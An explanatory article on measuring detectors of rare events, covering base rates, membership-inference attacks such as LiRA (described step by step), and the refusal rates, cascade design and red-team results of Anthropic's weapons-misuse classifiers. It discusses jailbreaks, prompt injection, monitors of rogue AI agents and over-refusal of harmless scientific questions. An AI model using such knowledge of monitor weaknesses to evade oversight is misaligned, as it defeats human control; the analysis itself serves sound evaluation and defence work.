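Ignoring the apps' dates also inflated scores, and for the detector MaMaDroid it did so more than the unrealistic mix of malware and benign apps. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test with 86% malware. With 10% malware in both training and test data, Pendlebury and colleagues got 0.83 when they split the apps at random and 0.32 when they trained only on apps older than the test apps.

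The next table isolates the effect of the mix by holding the detector's TPR at 70%, its FPR at 1%, and the number of items at 10,000.

| Share of malicious items | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 50 | 98.6% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 700 | 90 | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 70 | 99 | 41.4% | 98.7% |

The larger share of harmless items cuts precision by more than half. It also raises accuracy, because the detector is better at passing harmless items than at catching malicious ones. A paper that tested on the first mix could truthfully report a precision of 98.6%, but most of the alarms would be false for an operator facing the last mix.

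Some benchmarks now deliberately vary the proportion of malicious examples. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing and harmless websites, tests the same four models at base rates from 46% down to 0.05%. All four perform worse as phishing becomes rarer.

### What the team recommends

For rare attacks, Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and the precision-recall curve. They also want authors to discuss false positives relative to the number of harmless items, so readers can judge the workload. They find ROC curves useful for comparing detectors, but advise looking only at the part with a tolerable false-positive rate. They decline to prescribe one set of measures for every application.

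Where the test data contain too many attacks, "Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the true labels. This is a weak remedy, because too many attacks in the test data can inflate the MCC as well. For the detector in the last table, the MCC is 0.72 when half of the items are malicious, 0.53 at 1% and 0.21 at 0.1%. Publishing the TPR and FPR is more useful, since readers can then calculate precision for whatever base rate they expect.

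In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on the audit, Biggio (2024) writes that even extremely low FPRs are typically unacceptable in many security applications because attacks are very rare. That is true where each alarm takes a lot of work to check, but such rates are acceptable under Ulvila and Gaffney's cost calculation when a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

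The audit's percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole field, because the team chose the papers by hand as representative examples. Even in a random sample, three papers out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. Reading a paper also cannot establish how much a pitfall changed its results or how the detector would perform in use, since a good detector can have a badly written evaluation. Arp and colleagues measured the effect of some pitfalls in four case studies, including the one on Drebin, but they took these from fields in which they had published.

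### Papers that use language models

Three members of the team later joined a larger audit of research on large language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers published at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The nine did not include the base-rate fallacy or inappropriate performance measures, because the audit focused on problems that language models create or make worse. Its results therefore don't show whether those older mistakes have become less common.

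One of its findings does affect how far readers can rely on published error rates. 73.6% of the papers did not identify the exact model version used. Evertz and colleagues ran the same hate-speech detector on different versions of GPT-4. It had a precision of 87% and a TPR of 82% with one version, and a precision of 96% and a TPR of 41% with another. An operator who knows only that a detector uses "GPT-4" cannot tell which results to expect.

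Two smaller reviews address the question more directly. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. Only three have a usable FPR, and two have none, so readers cannot calculate their precision at any base rate. Similar gaps occur outside research on language models. In *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues could recover usable error rates from only five of 21 articles on intrusion detection, although they lacked the full text of six.

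Unrealistic mixes are still easy to find, but some authors now warn about them. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), which tests language models on sorting suspicious programs, uses 50% malware and cautions that precision would be substantially lower in practice. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) gives a similar warning about its nearly balanced set of 1,500 emails. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tests only on vulnerable functions and explains that this makes false alarms impossible and precision always 100%. Under Arp and colleagues' criteria, a paper that limits its claims in this way may not count as committing the base-rate fallacy, but its readers still do not learn how many alarms would be false.

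*StepShield* (2026) is more optimistic. It tests monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour. The best monitor has a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. Rogue cases make up 8.1% of the test set, which the paper treats as a realistic base rate, and at that rate precision is 60%. If only 1% of cases were rogue, precision would be 15%, and at 0.1% it would be under 2%.

A precision estimate based on a realistic share of attacks can still be wrong if the harmless examples are unrealistic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it was protecting. When protecting Llama 2, it flagged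 23.6% of these prompts and caught 96.5% of the attacks. If one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, its precision would be 4%, rather than the 16% an operator would expect from the intended FPR of 5%.

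## Membership inference and the move to low false-positive rates

Arp and colleagues advise looking only at the part of the ROC curve with a tolerable false-positive rate. Privacy researchers apply a stricter version of this advice to membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person has the disease. Developers run membership inference attacks on their own models to see how much information about the training data leaks.

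Most papers on these attacks reported either the AUROC or the accuracy on an equal mix of members (records that were in the training data) and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that both measures are inadequate and proposed reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less.

### Two attacks with the same accuracy

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. If each attack is run on 200,000 people, half of them members, both give 100,100 correct answers on average. Attack A's total consists of all 200 people in its known group and half of the other 199,800.

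The two attacks have the same accuracy, but attack A can identify about 100 members with certainty. A positive prediction from attack B is almost no evidence of membership, because its likelihood ratio is 50.05 / 49.95, or 1.002.

The TPR distinguishes the two attacks only when it is measured at a low enough FPR. Attack A can reach any FPR by adding some of its guesses to its certain answers, and attack B can lower its FPR by keeping only a random sample of its positive predictions. At an FPR of 10%, attack A identifies 10.1% of members and attack B identifies 10.02%. At 0.1%, attack A identifies twice as many as attack B, and at 0.001% about 100 times as many.

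Real attacks can fail in the same way. The simplest one, from Yeom and colleagues, uses the model's loss, which measures how far its prediction is from the right answer. Models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so the attack flags records with a low loss as members. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a model that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. The attack was 60% accurate, but its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack is therefore good at identifying images that were not in the training data, which is a much smaller threat to privacy.

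### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss attack applies one threshold to every record, although some records are much easier than others. A model may classify a typical photograph of an aeroplane confidently whether or not it trained on that photograph. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (for "likelihood ratio attack"), judges each record by its own standard:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models", which imitate the target model, on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the record in question and half do not. Most of the experiments used 256 shadow models.
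2. The attacker takes each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the scaled values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
4. The attacker gets the target model's scaled confidence and divides its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.
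5. If this ratio is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the scaled confidence for an unusual photograph averages 6 in models that trained on it and 3 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target model is 99.8% confident, which is 6.2 on the scaled measure. That value is about 170 times as likely if the model trained on the photograph as if it did not. For an easy photograph with averages of 6.2 and 6.0, the same confidence gives a ratio of about 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

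The Neyman-Pearson lemma proves that thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible TPR at any chosen FPR. LiRA only approximates this ideal, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes normal distributions. But the normality assumption lets an attacker use the fitted curve to estimate the probability of something that happens once in 1,000 models. An attacker with 128 shadow models trained without the record has too few to measure that probability directly.

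### How the attacks compared

The next table gives results for LiRA and five earlier attacks, each labelled with its paper's first author. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 image classes.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.001% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.001% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
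| Shokri | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Watson | 59.1% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Sablayrolles | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Long's attack is the least accurate of the six, but on CIFAR-10 it has the highest true-positive rate of the earlier attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It gives confident predictions only for outliers, which limits its average accuracy.

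Carlini and colleagues describe LiRA as ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low FPRs. That fits the results on these two datasets at an FPR of 0.001%, where LiRA caught 12 to 22 times as many members as the next best attack. At 0.1%, it caught about four times as many. On WikiText-103, a text dataset, LiRA had a TPR of 1.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for Watson's attack.

The AUROC would have hidden much of this. When Carlini and colleagues tried several ways of scaling the confidence in step 2, the AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.72, while performance at low FPRs varied by orders of magnitude.

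Carlini and colleagues therefore plot ROC curves on logarithmic axes, where each tenfold change takes up the same distance. On an ordinary plot one metre wide, all FPRs below 0.1% fit into the first millimetre. On a logarithmic plot of the same width running from 0.001% to 100%, the range from 0.001% to 0.1% takes up 40 centimetres. Random guessing is still a diagonal line, and the loss attack, which looks reasonably good on the ordinary plot, drops below that line at low FPRs. They recommend always publishing the full logarithmic curve, because the TPR at a single FPR is only a summary.

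LiRA's success also depends on how the developer trained the target model. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and got a TPR of 10.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. Standard techniques to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely (overfitting) reduced the TPR to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it further, to 0.5%. Neither change made the models less accurate at classifying images.

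### What carries over to rare events

Axelsson wanted a low FPR because intrusions are rare, whereas Carlini and colleagues wanted one because they judged privacy by the worst case. An attack that reliably exposes a few people in a sensitive dataset has succeeded, even if it reveals nothing about anyone else. Their argument does not depend on members being rare, and half of the records in their tests were members. They preferred the TPR and FPR to precision because precision depends on what share of the population is in the training data, which may be unknown.

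The criticism of average measures in membership inference applies equally to detectors of rare events, as does the logarithmic plot, but the tolerance of a low TPR does not carry over. A privacy attack that finds 8.4% of members reveals a serious leak, but a monitor that catches 8.4% of attacks misses about eleven out of twelve, and attackers may learn which ones it misses. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reverses the measure for cases where misses are the worse mistake, such as copyright enforcement. It fixes the share of members missed at a low value and reports how many non-members the method correctly clears.

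A low FPR also does not guarantee high precision. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the original attack at an FPR of about 0.1%, precision was 99% if half the records were members, 92% if 10% were, and 51% if 1% were. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated published results with a more realistic base rate. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset kept a precision of at least 95%.

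The fixed FPR therefore has to suit the base rate. *DIME* (2026), which presents an attack on image generators, uses the TPR at an FPR of 1% to measure confident claims about individual records. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector with that FPR would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one, even if it caught every target. At the 0.1% FPR used by Carlini and colleagues, it would raise about 100.

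An FPR of 1% can still mean a manageable workload if the detector judges few items. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for intruders who search a company's directory of users and computers. The detector judges only uncommon kinds of query, so an FPR of 1% meant 0.17 false alarms per customer per day, which met the security team's request for fewer than one.

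### How many harmless items a test needs

If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless items, its true FPR is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This rule gives the test size needed to support a claim of a very low FPR. If the true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms on n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n and smaller when p is higher.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, because a complication that has not happened yet may still happen. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators also use the rule, but warns that it can make side effects seem more common than they are. The rule gives an upper limit, so a detector tested on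 few items may be much better than the limit suggests.

Showing that an FPR is below 1% takes 300 harmless items, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. Axelsson's standard of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, and more if the detector raises any false alarms during the test:

| False alarms in the test | Harmless items needed to show an FPR below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
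| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 1,700,000 |

The detector also has to be considerably better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true FPR were 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 300,000 items. If its true FPR were 1 in a million, the chance would be 74%.

These figures assume that the items are independent. If 300,000 messages come from 1,000 users who each send much the same thing every day, the effective sample size is closer to 1,000. The messages must also resemble the traffic the detector will process in use.

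Carlini and colleagues' results at an FPR of 0.001% are near the limit of what their data can support. Each CIFAR-10 model had 25,000 non-members to test on, so an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to a quarter of one image. They repeated the attack ten times, for a total of 250,000 judgments, of which two or three would be false alarms at that rate. Even if the judgments were independent, two false alarms would be consistent with a true FPR from about 0.0001% to 0.003%. This uncertainty probably doesn't explain LiRA's large lead over the other attacks, but it makes the exact TPRs at 0.001% less reliable than those at 0.1%.

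### Setting the threshold on the test data

Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the desired FPR on the test set and then report the TPR on the same data, so the FPR is correct by construction. In use, an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the items it will be applied to.

Jebreel and Sánchez measured the difference this makes by setting LiRA's threshold for an FPR of 0.001% in two ways. When they used the target model's own scores, the threshold had to lie above every non-member's score, because one false alarm among roughly 25,000 non-members would exceed the target rate. The measured FPR was therefore zero, and precision was 100% at any base rate. But a threshold set at the highest score among 25,000 harmless items will flag, on average, one in 25,001 new harmless items (0.004%), even if the new items come from the same source.

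A real attacker does not know which of the target model's records are members, so Jebreel and Sánchez also set the threshold from the shadow models alone. For the original, overfitted CIFAR-10 models, this worked fairly well, with an average FPR of 0.002%. For models trained to avoid overfitting, the average FPR was 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate. If 1% of records were members, average precision across these models would be 67% instead of 100%.

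Even 67% overstates how often alarms are correct, because it gives every model equal weight, including those with only a few alarms. Only about 6% of the alarms from all the models combined are correct. The FPR varied so much between models that a few must have produced most of the false alarms, and the attacker has no obvious way to know beforehand which ones. The problem was smaller at an intended FPR of 0.1%, where the same kind of model had an average actual FPR of 0.19%.

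The records that LiRA flags also change from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez trained the models 12 times, changing only the random seed. At the 0.001% setting, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of images by vulnerability was more stable, so they consider LiRA better suited to ranking records than to picking out a few.

### Errors hidden in an average

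*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further errors, both of which make models look leakier than they are.

One comes from training all the shadow models on samples from the same fixed pool of data. Each sample often contains half the pool, so the samples overlap and the models differ less than they would if each had fresh data. According to sampling theory, this should multiply the variance by 1 − N/N₊, where N is the sample size and N₊ is the pool size. When each sample is half the pool, the estimated variance is half the true one. The two fitted curves are then too narrow and overlap too little, so under Jälkö and colleagues' formula, a true AUROC of 0.70 would appear as 0.77.

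The simplest correction is to divide the variance by the same factor. This can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training and does not depend on the pool. On the Adult dataset of tabular records, the correction tended to make the attack look too weak when the samples were a large share of the pool. Estimating the two kinds of variation separately generally gave better results but required training more models.

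The other error comes from pooling scores. Measuring a low FPR separately for each record takes thousands of models, so researchers usually combine the scores of many records and apply one threshold to all of them. Jälkö and colleagues prove that this controls only the average FPR. An average of 0.1% could mean 1% for a tenth of the records and zero for the rest. In their experiments at an FPR of 1%, pooling overstated the average TPR compared with a record-by-record calculation based on 4,096 shadow models. They correct this by rescaling each record's scores before pooling, so that its non-member scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this change, 64 shadow models were enough to come close to the record-by-record result.

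An operator who applies one threshold to all users has a similar problem. If the overall FPR is 0.1%, the rate for chemists or security researchers may be several times higher, because their harmless questions look more like misuse.

Even a correct average can hide the people most at risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite work by Aerni and colleagues in which the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for individual records. Carlini and colleagues introduced the TPR at low FPR to capture the worst case, but researchers usually average it over records. Using it to find the most exposed record would take too many models, so Jälkö and colleagues suggest considering a separate AUROC for each record. Carlini and colleagues had rejected AUROC, and Jälkö and colleagues concede that it may miss leaks that occur with low probability.

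### Targets labelled as harmless

All these calculations assume that the harmless test items are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 is a target that nobody noticed. A detector with a TPR of 70% and a true FPR of 0.001% will flag most of these targets, but the test will count them as false alarms. The measured FPR will be 0.071%, about 71 times the true rate.

*FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) studies this problem at Amazon, where undetected fraud is recorded as legitimate business. Honest customers may be recorded as fraudulent much less often, because they complain when they are blocked. In the paper's experiments, hidden fraud made the measured FPR up to 190% too high. An operator who trusts such a figure will set the threshold too high and let more fraud through.

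Tittelfitz proves that correcting wrong labels by relabelling the detector's highest-scoring "legitimate" items as fraud makes the FPR look too low, even when the number of relabelled items is exactly right. Among all cleaning methods that relabel the right number of items and make equally many mistakes, this one gives the lowest FPR estimate.

Suppose a test set contains 100,000 items labelled legitimate, but 100 of them are really fraud. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 170 items, of which 70 are fraudulent and 100 are legitimate. The true FPR is 0.10%, but the FPR measured with the uncorrected labels is 0.17%. If the operator relabels the 100 highest-scoring items as fraud, only 70 apparent false alarms remain and the measured FPR falls to 0.07%. At any threshold strict enough to flag 100 items or fewer, the measured FPR would be zero regardless of how many of those flags were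 wrong.

The cleaning mistakes fall on the same items that the detector gets wrong. Tittelfitz recommends methods whose mistakes are less tied to the detector's scores. One is to train many small models on separate slices of the data and use their votes to identify wrong labels. This gave accurate FPR estimates in most of his tests. At a low FPR, there are also few enough apparent false alarms for people to read them all, though they should judge each one without seeing its score.

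Data for testing AI monitors contain similar errors. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* found a request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system among the items labelled harmless. The detector had flagged it, which the test counted as a false alarm. Using another AI model's judgments as the reference, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Telling FIBS* that 0.74% of the labels are wrong in their dataset for training detectors of AI deception. That error rate is small for training data, but if 0.74% of the "honest" items in a test set were really deceptive, a detector with a TPR of 70% would appear to have an FPR of at least 0.5%, even if it never raised a false alarm.

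## Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse

The operator of a live detector usually has no labels but can still count its alarms. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published these counts for its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of rules that defines which content is allowed. Anthropic has Claude write example exchanges based on the rules and trains the classifiers on those exchanges.

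### From 0.38% to 0.05%

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic reported that the first version raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for its successor, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change as an 87% drop. But the 0.38-point and 0.05% figures were measured differently.

For the first, Anthropic took a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and compared how often Claude refused with and without the classifiers. The increase of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The data are about as consistent with no increase as with one twice as large.

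The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the new system would refuse. It comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally classifies live traffic without acting on the results. Anthropic's web summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly the same as the flag rate if harmful queries are rare.

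Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the first-generation design and measured it on production traffic, which gives a fairer comparison. The table sets the rebuilt system's compute use at 100.

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 27.8 |
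| Final system, a probe followed by a language model | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than the rebuilt system's. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, so the last step greatly reduced the computation needed but did not reduce refusals. Most of the apparent improvement is the drop from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.073% in the rebuilt version, which the paper does not explain. Sampling error in the older figure could account for much of that drop. The measurement periods may also differ, since all four rates come from the first week after deployment according to one caption, while the text describes a month-long trial for the final system.

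### How the cascade works

The final system has two stages:

1. While Claude writes a reply, a linear probe computes a score at each token (a word or part of a word) from a weighted sum of Claude's activations.
2. If the running average of these scores passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
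3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second classifier's score. Both scores are logits, log(p / (1 − p)), the scale that LiRA uses for a model's confidence.
4. If the total is too high, the system blocks the reply. Otherwise the user notices nothing.

Suppose the probe's score is 2, a probability of 88%, and the second classifier's is −4, or 1.8%. The combined score is −0.7, or 33%. If the system blocked anything above 50%, it would block based on the probe's score alone but not on the combined score.

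The first stage can have a high FPR because its false alarms only use extra computing time. Of 10 million exchanges, the probe escalates about 550,000 and the system refuses 5,000, so the second stage clears about 99% of the exchanges it checks. If every escalation were a refusal, Claude would refuse one exchange in 18. A missed target is more serious than a false alarm at the first stage, because the second classifier never sees exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold in the earlier cascade of two language models low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples, which are exchanges from people hired to attack the system.

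In that earlier cascade, the first model was about a third the size of the second. The first read all traffic and the second read about 10% of it, so screening took 77% of the computation. A probe can screen with almost no extra computation because it reuses numbers that Claude has already computed. Kramár and colleagues studied a similar cascade for Gemini at Google.

A second stage prevents more false alarms when its mistakes overlap less with the first stage's. Suppose the second classifier would refuse 0.1% of harmless exchanges on its own. If its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, the probe would escalate only 5.5% of the exchanges in that 0.1%, and the cascade would refuse 0.0055% of harmless exchanges. If the probe escalated everything in that 0.1%, the cascade would still refuse 0.1%, so it would save computation but prevent no false alarms.

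The earlier cascade gives weak evidence that both classifiers tend to wrongly flag the same harmless conversations. Used alone, its second stage flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With 10% of traffic escalated to that stage, the refusal rate would be about 0.01% if the two stages made mistakes independently. The measured rate on production traffic was 0.036%, but some of the gap could come from differences between WildChat and Claude's traffic.

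Cunningham and colleagues measured agreement between classifiers with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers rank the same items. The correlation was lower between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers, which helps explain why combining a probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining two language models. But they measured it on jailbreak attempts, so it is evidence about missed attacks and doesn't show whether the classifiers make the same mistakes on harmless questions.

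In these experiments they also chose the weights for each pair of classifiers on the test set, which is one of the ten pitfalls in Arp and colleagues' audit. This probably made little difference, because equal weights worked almost as well for the pair that combined the probe with the external classifier.

### Training the probe against false alarms

A probe that can interrupt a reply has to be right at every token, because one false alarm would block the rest of the reply. The training data make this difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating them as harmless.

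Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token has little effect. For example, a single score of 4 among fifteen scores of −4 gives an average of −3.5. They also weighted the training loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. The positions that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful therefore dominate the loss.

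Suppose a harmless exchange has 100 positions, and the averaged score is −4 at 99 of them and 4 at the last. The penalty is about 0.018 at each of the 99 and 4.02 at the last. An ordinary average gives a loss of 0.058. With the new weights, the last position gets 97% of the weight and the loss is 3.9, or 67 times as high, so the probe learns to avoid even one confident false alarm. In an exchange that turns harmful later, the harmless opening gets almost no weight because its scores are low, so the probe can score it as harmless without penalty.

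Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together worked best. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, though the paper gives no figure for this.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% implies

The flag rate sets a limit on precision even when nobody has labelled the traffic. A detector cannot correctly flag more targets than there are, so

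precision = (π × TPR) / flag rate ≤ π / flag rate

Anthropic has not published the base rate of harmful exchanges. If we assume it is 1 in 100,000, then 10 million exchanges would include 100 harmful ones. The system would refuse 5,000 exchanges (0.05%), and at most 100 of those refusals would be correct, a precision of at most 2%. A flag rate of 0.38% would mean 38,000 refusals and a precision of at most 0.26%.

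| Assumed base rate | Highest precision at 0.05% | At 0.073% | At 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.026% |

At least one exchange in 4,000 would have to be harmful for half of the refusals to be correct. The 2% limit also assumes that the system catches every harmful exchange. With a TPR of 70%, it falls to 1.4%.

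An unplanned test suggests that harmful exchanges may be much rarer than 1 in 100,000, at least in one population. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months the classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to Claude to help improve it. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. It had used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

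At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, there would have been about 1,330 harmful exchanges. The search may have missed some, and paid contractors doing mostly short tasks don't represent the public well. The public's base rate is above zero. Anthropic (2026) includes biological misuse among the malicious activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but doesn't give a rate.

### Detection under attack

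Anthropic measured detection by red-teaming, with bounties of up to $35,000 for strategies that got detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. Participants made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a strategy that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would have gotten such answers to all eight.

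One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the rebuilt first generation (13 in 695,000). This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but a single event is weak evidence. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The hours of failed attempts are also inconclusive. In a week-long public challenge to the first generation, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

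These figures count successful strategies per attempt, so they are not TPRs, and an attacker with one good strategy can use it repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues came closest to measuring a TPR at a low FPR, in a test on about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%. Real attackers may behave differently, and measuring the TPR on real traffic would require finding the harmful exchanges the system missed.

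Universal jailbreaks matter more to Anthropic than the average TPR because it assumes, in a February 2026 risk report, that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each harmful exchange had an independent 70% chance of being caught, the chance of getting 30 answers without being caught would be about 2 in 10 quadrillion. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because once it works on one question, it is likely to work on the next.

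Anthropic does report a TPR and a false-positive count for a separate classifier of questions about nuclear weapons. In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all cases correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test cases were weapons questions. Anthropic says there were hundreds of cases. If there were 500, only about 135 were harmless, and the absence of false alarms among 135 cases shows only that the FPR is below about 2.2%. Anthropic says the result suggests that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but the test is too small to support that.

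### Blocking and alerting

A precision of 2% would be unworkable for Axelsson's security officer, who has to investigate every alarm. A Constitutional Classifier blocks the reply automatically, so no analyst spends time on its alarms. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alarms an hour, one analyst would need about 417 hours to read the 5,000 refusals from 10 million exchanges, and nearly 46,000 hours to read the 550,000 escalations.

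Ulvila and Gaffney's calculation shows when blocking is worthwhile. If the system catches all 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly refuses 4,900 others, it does more good than harm as long as letting one harmful reply through is more than 49 times as bad as one wrong refusal. At a base rate of 1 in a million, it must be more than 499 times as bad. Most people would accept either ratio for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, even if many people who ask prohibited questions are only curious. Precision this low would not justify closing accounts or calling the police.

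Anthropic had also planned to search for past misuse with slower classifiers that could be more accurate. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because it had not found the results "actionable enough". Anthropic doesn't say how many of the alarms were false, but low precision would be an obvious explanation.

Blocking alone lets an attacker try again, a weakness that alerts could address. At a TPR of 70%, an attacker who keeps rephrasing would need about 100 attempts to get 30 answers, and the other 70 attempts would be blocked. An average user would be refused once in 2,000 exchanges. Counting refusals by account would therefore separate attackers from average users much better than any single refusal does, although a toxicologist might also be refused often. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days,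 partly to find attacks that spread across many requests.

### Who pays for the false alarms

The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all users. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology or chemistry and accounted for all the refusals, Claude would refuse 5% of those exchanges, affecting students, doctors and researchers.

This became more obvious with Fable 5, whose classifiers cover far more than the earlier ones. They are meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). At launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If sessions had 20 queries each and flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 1% of sessions.

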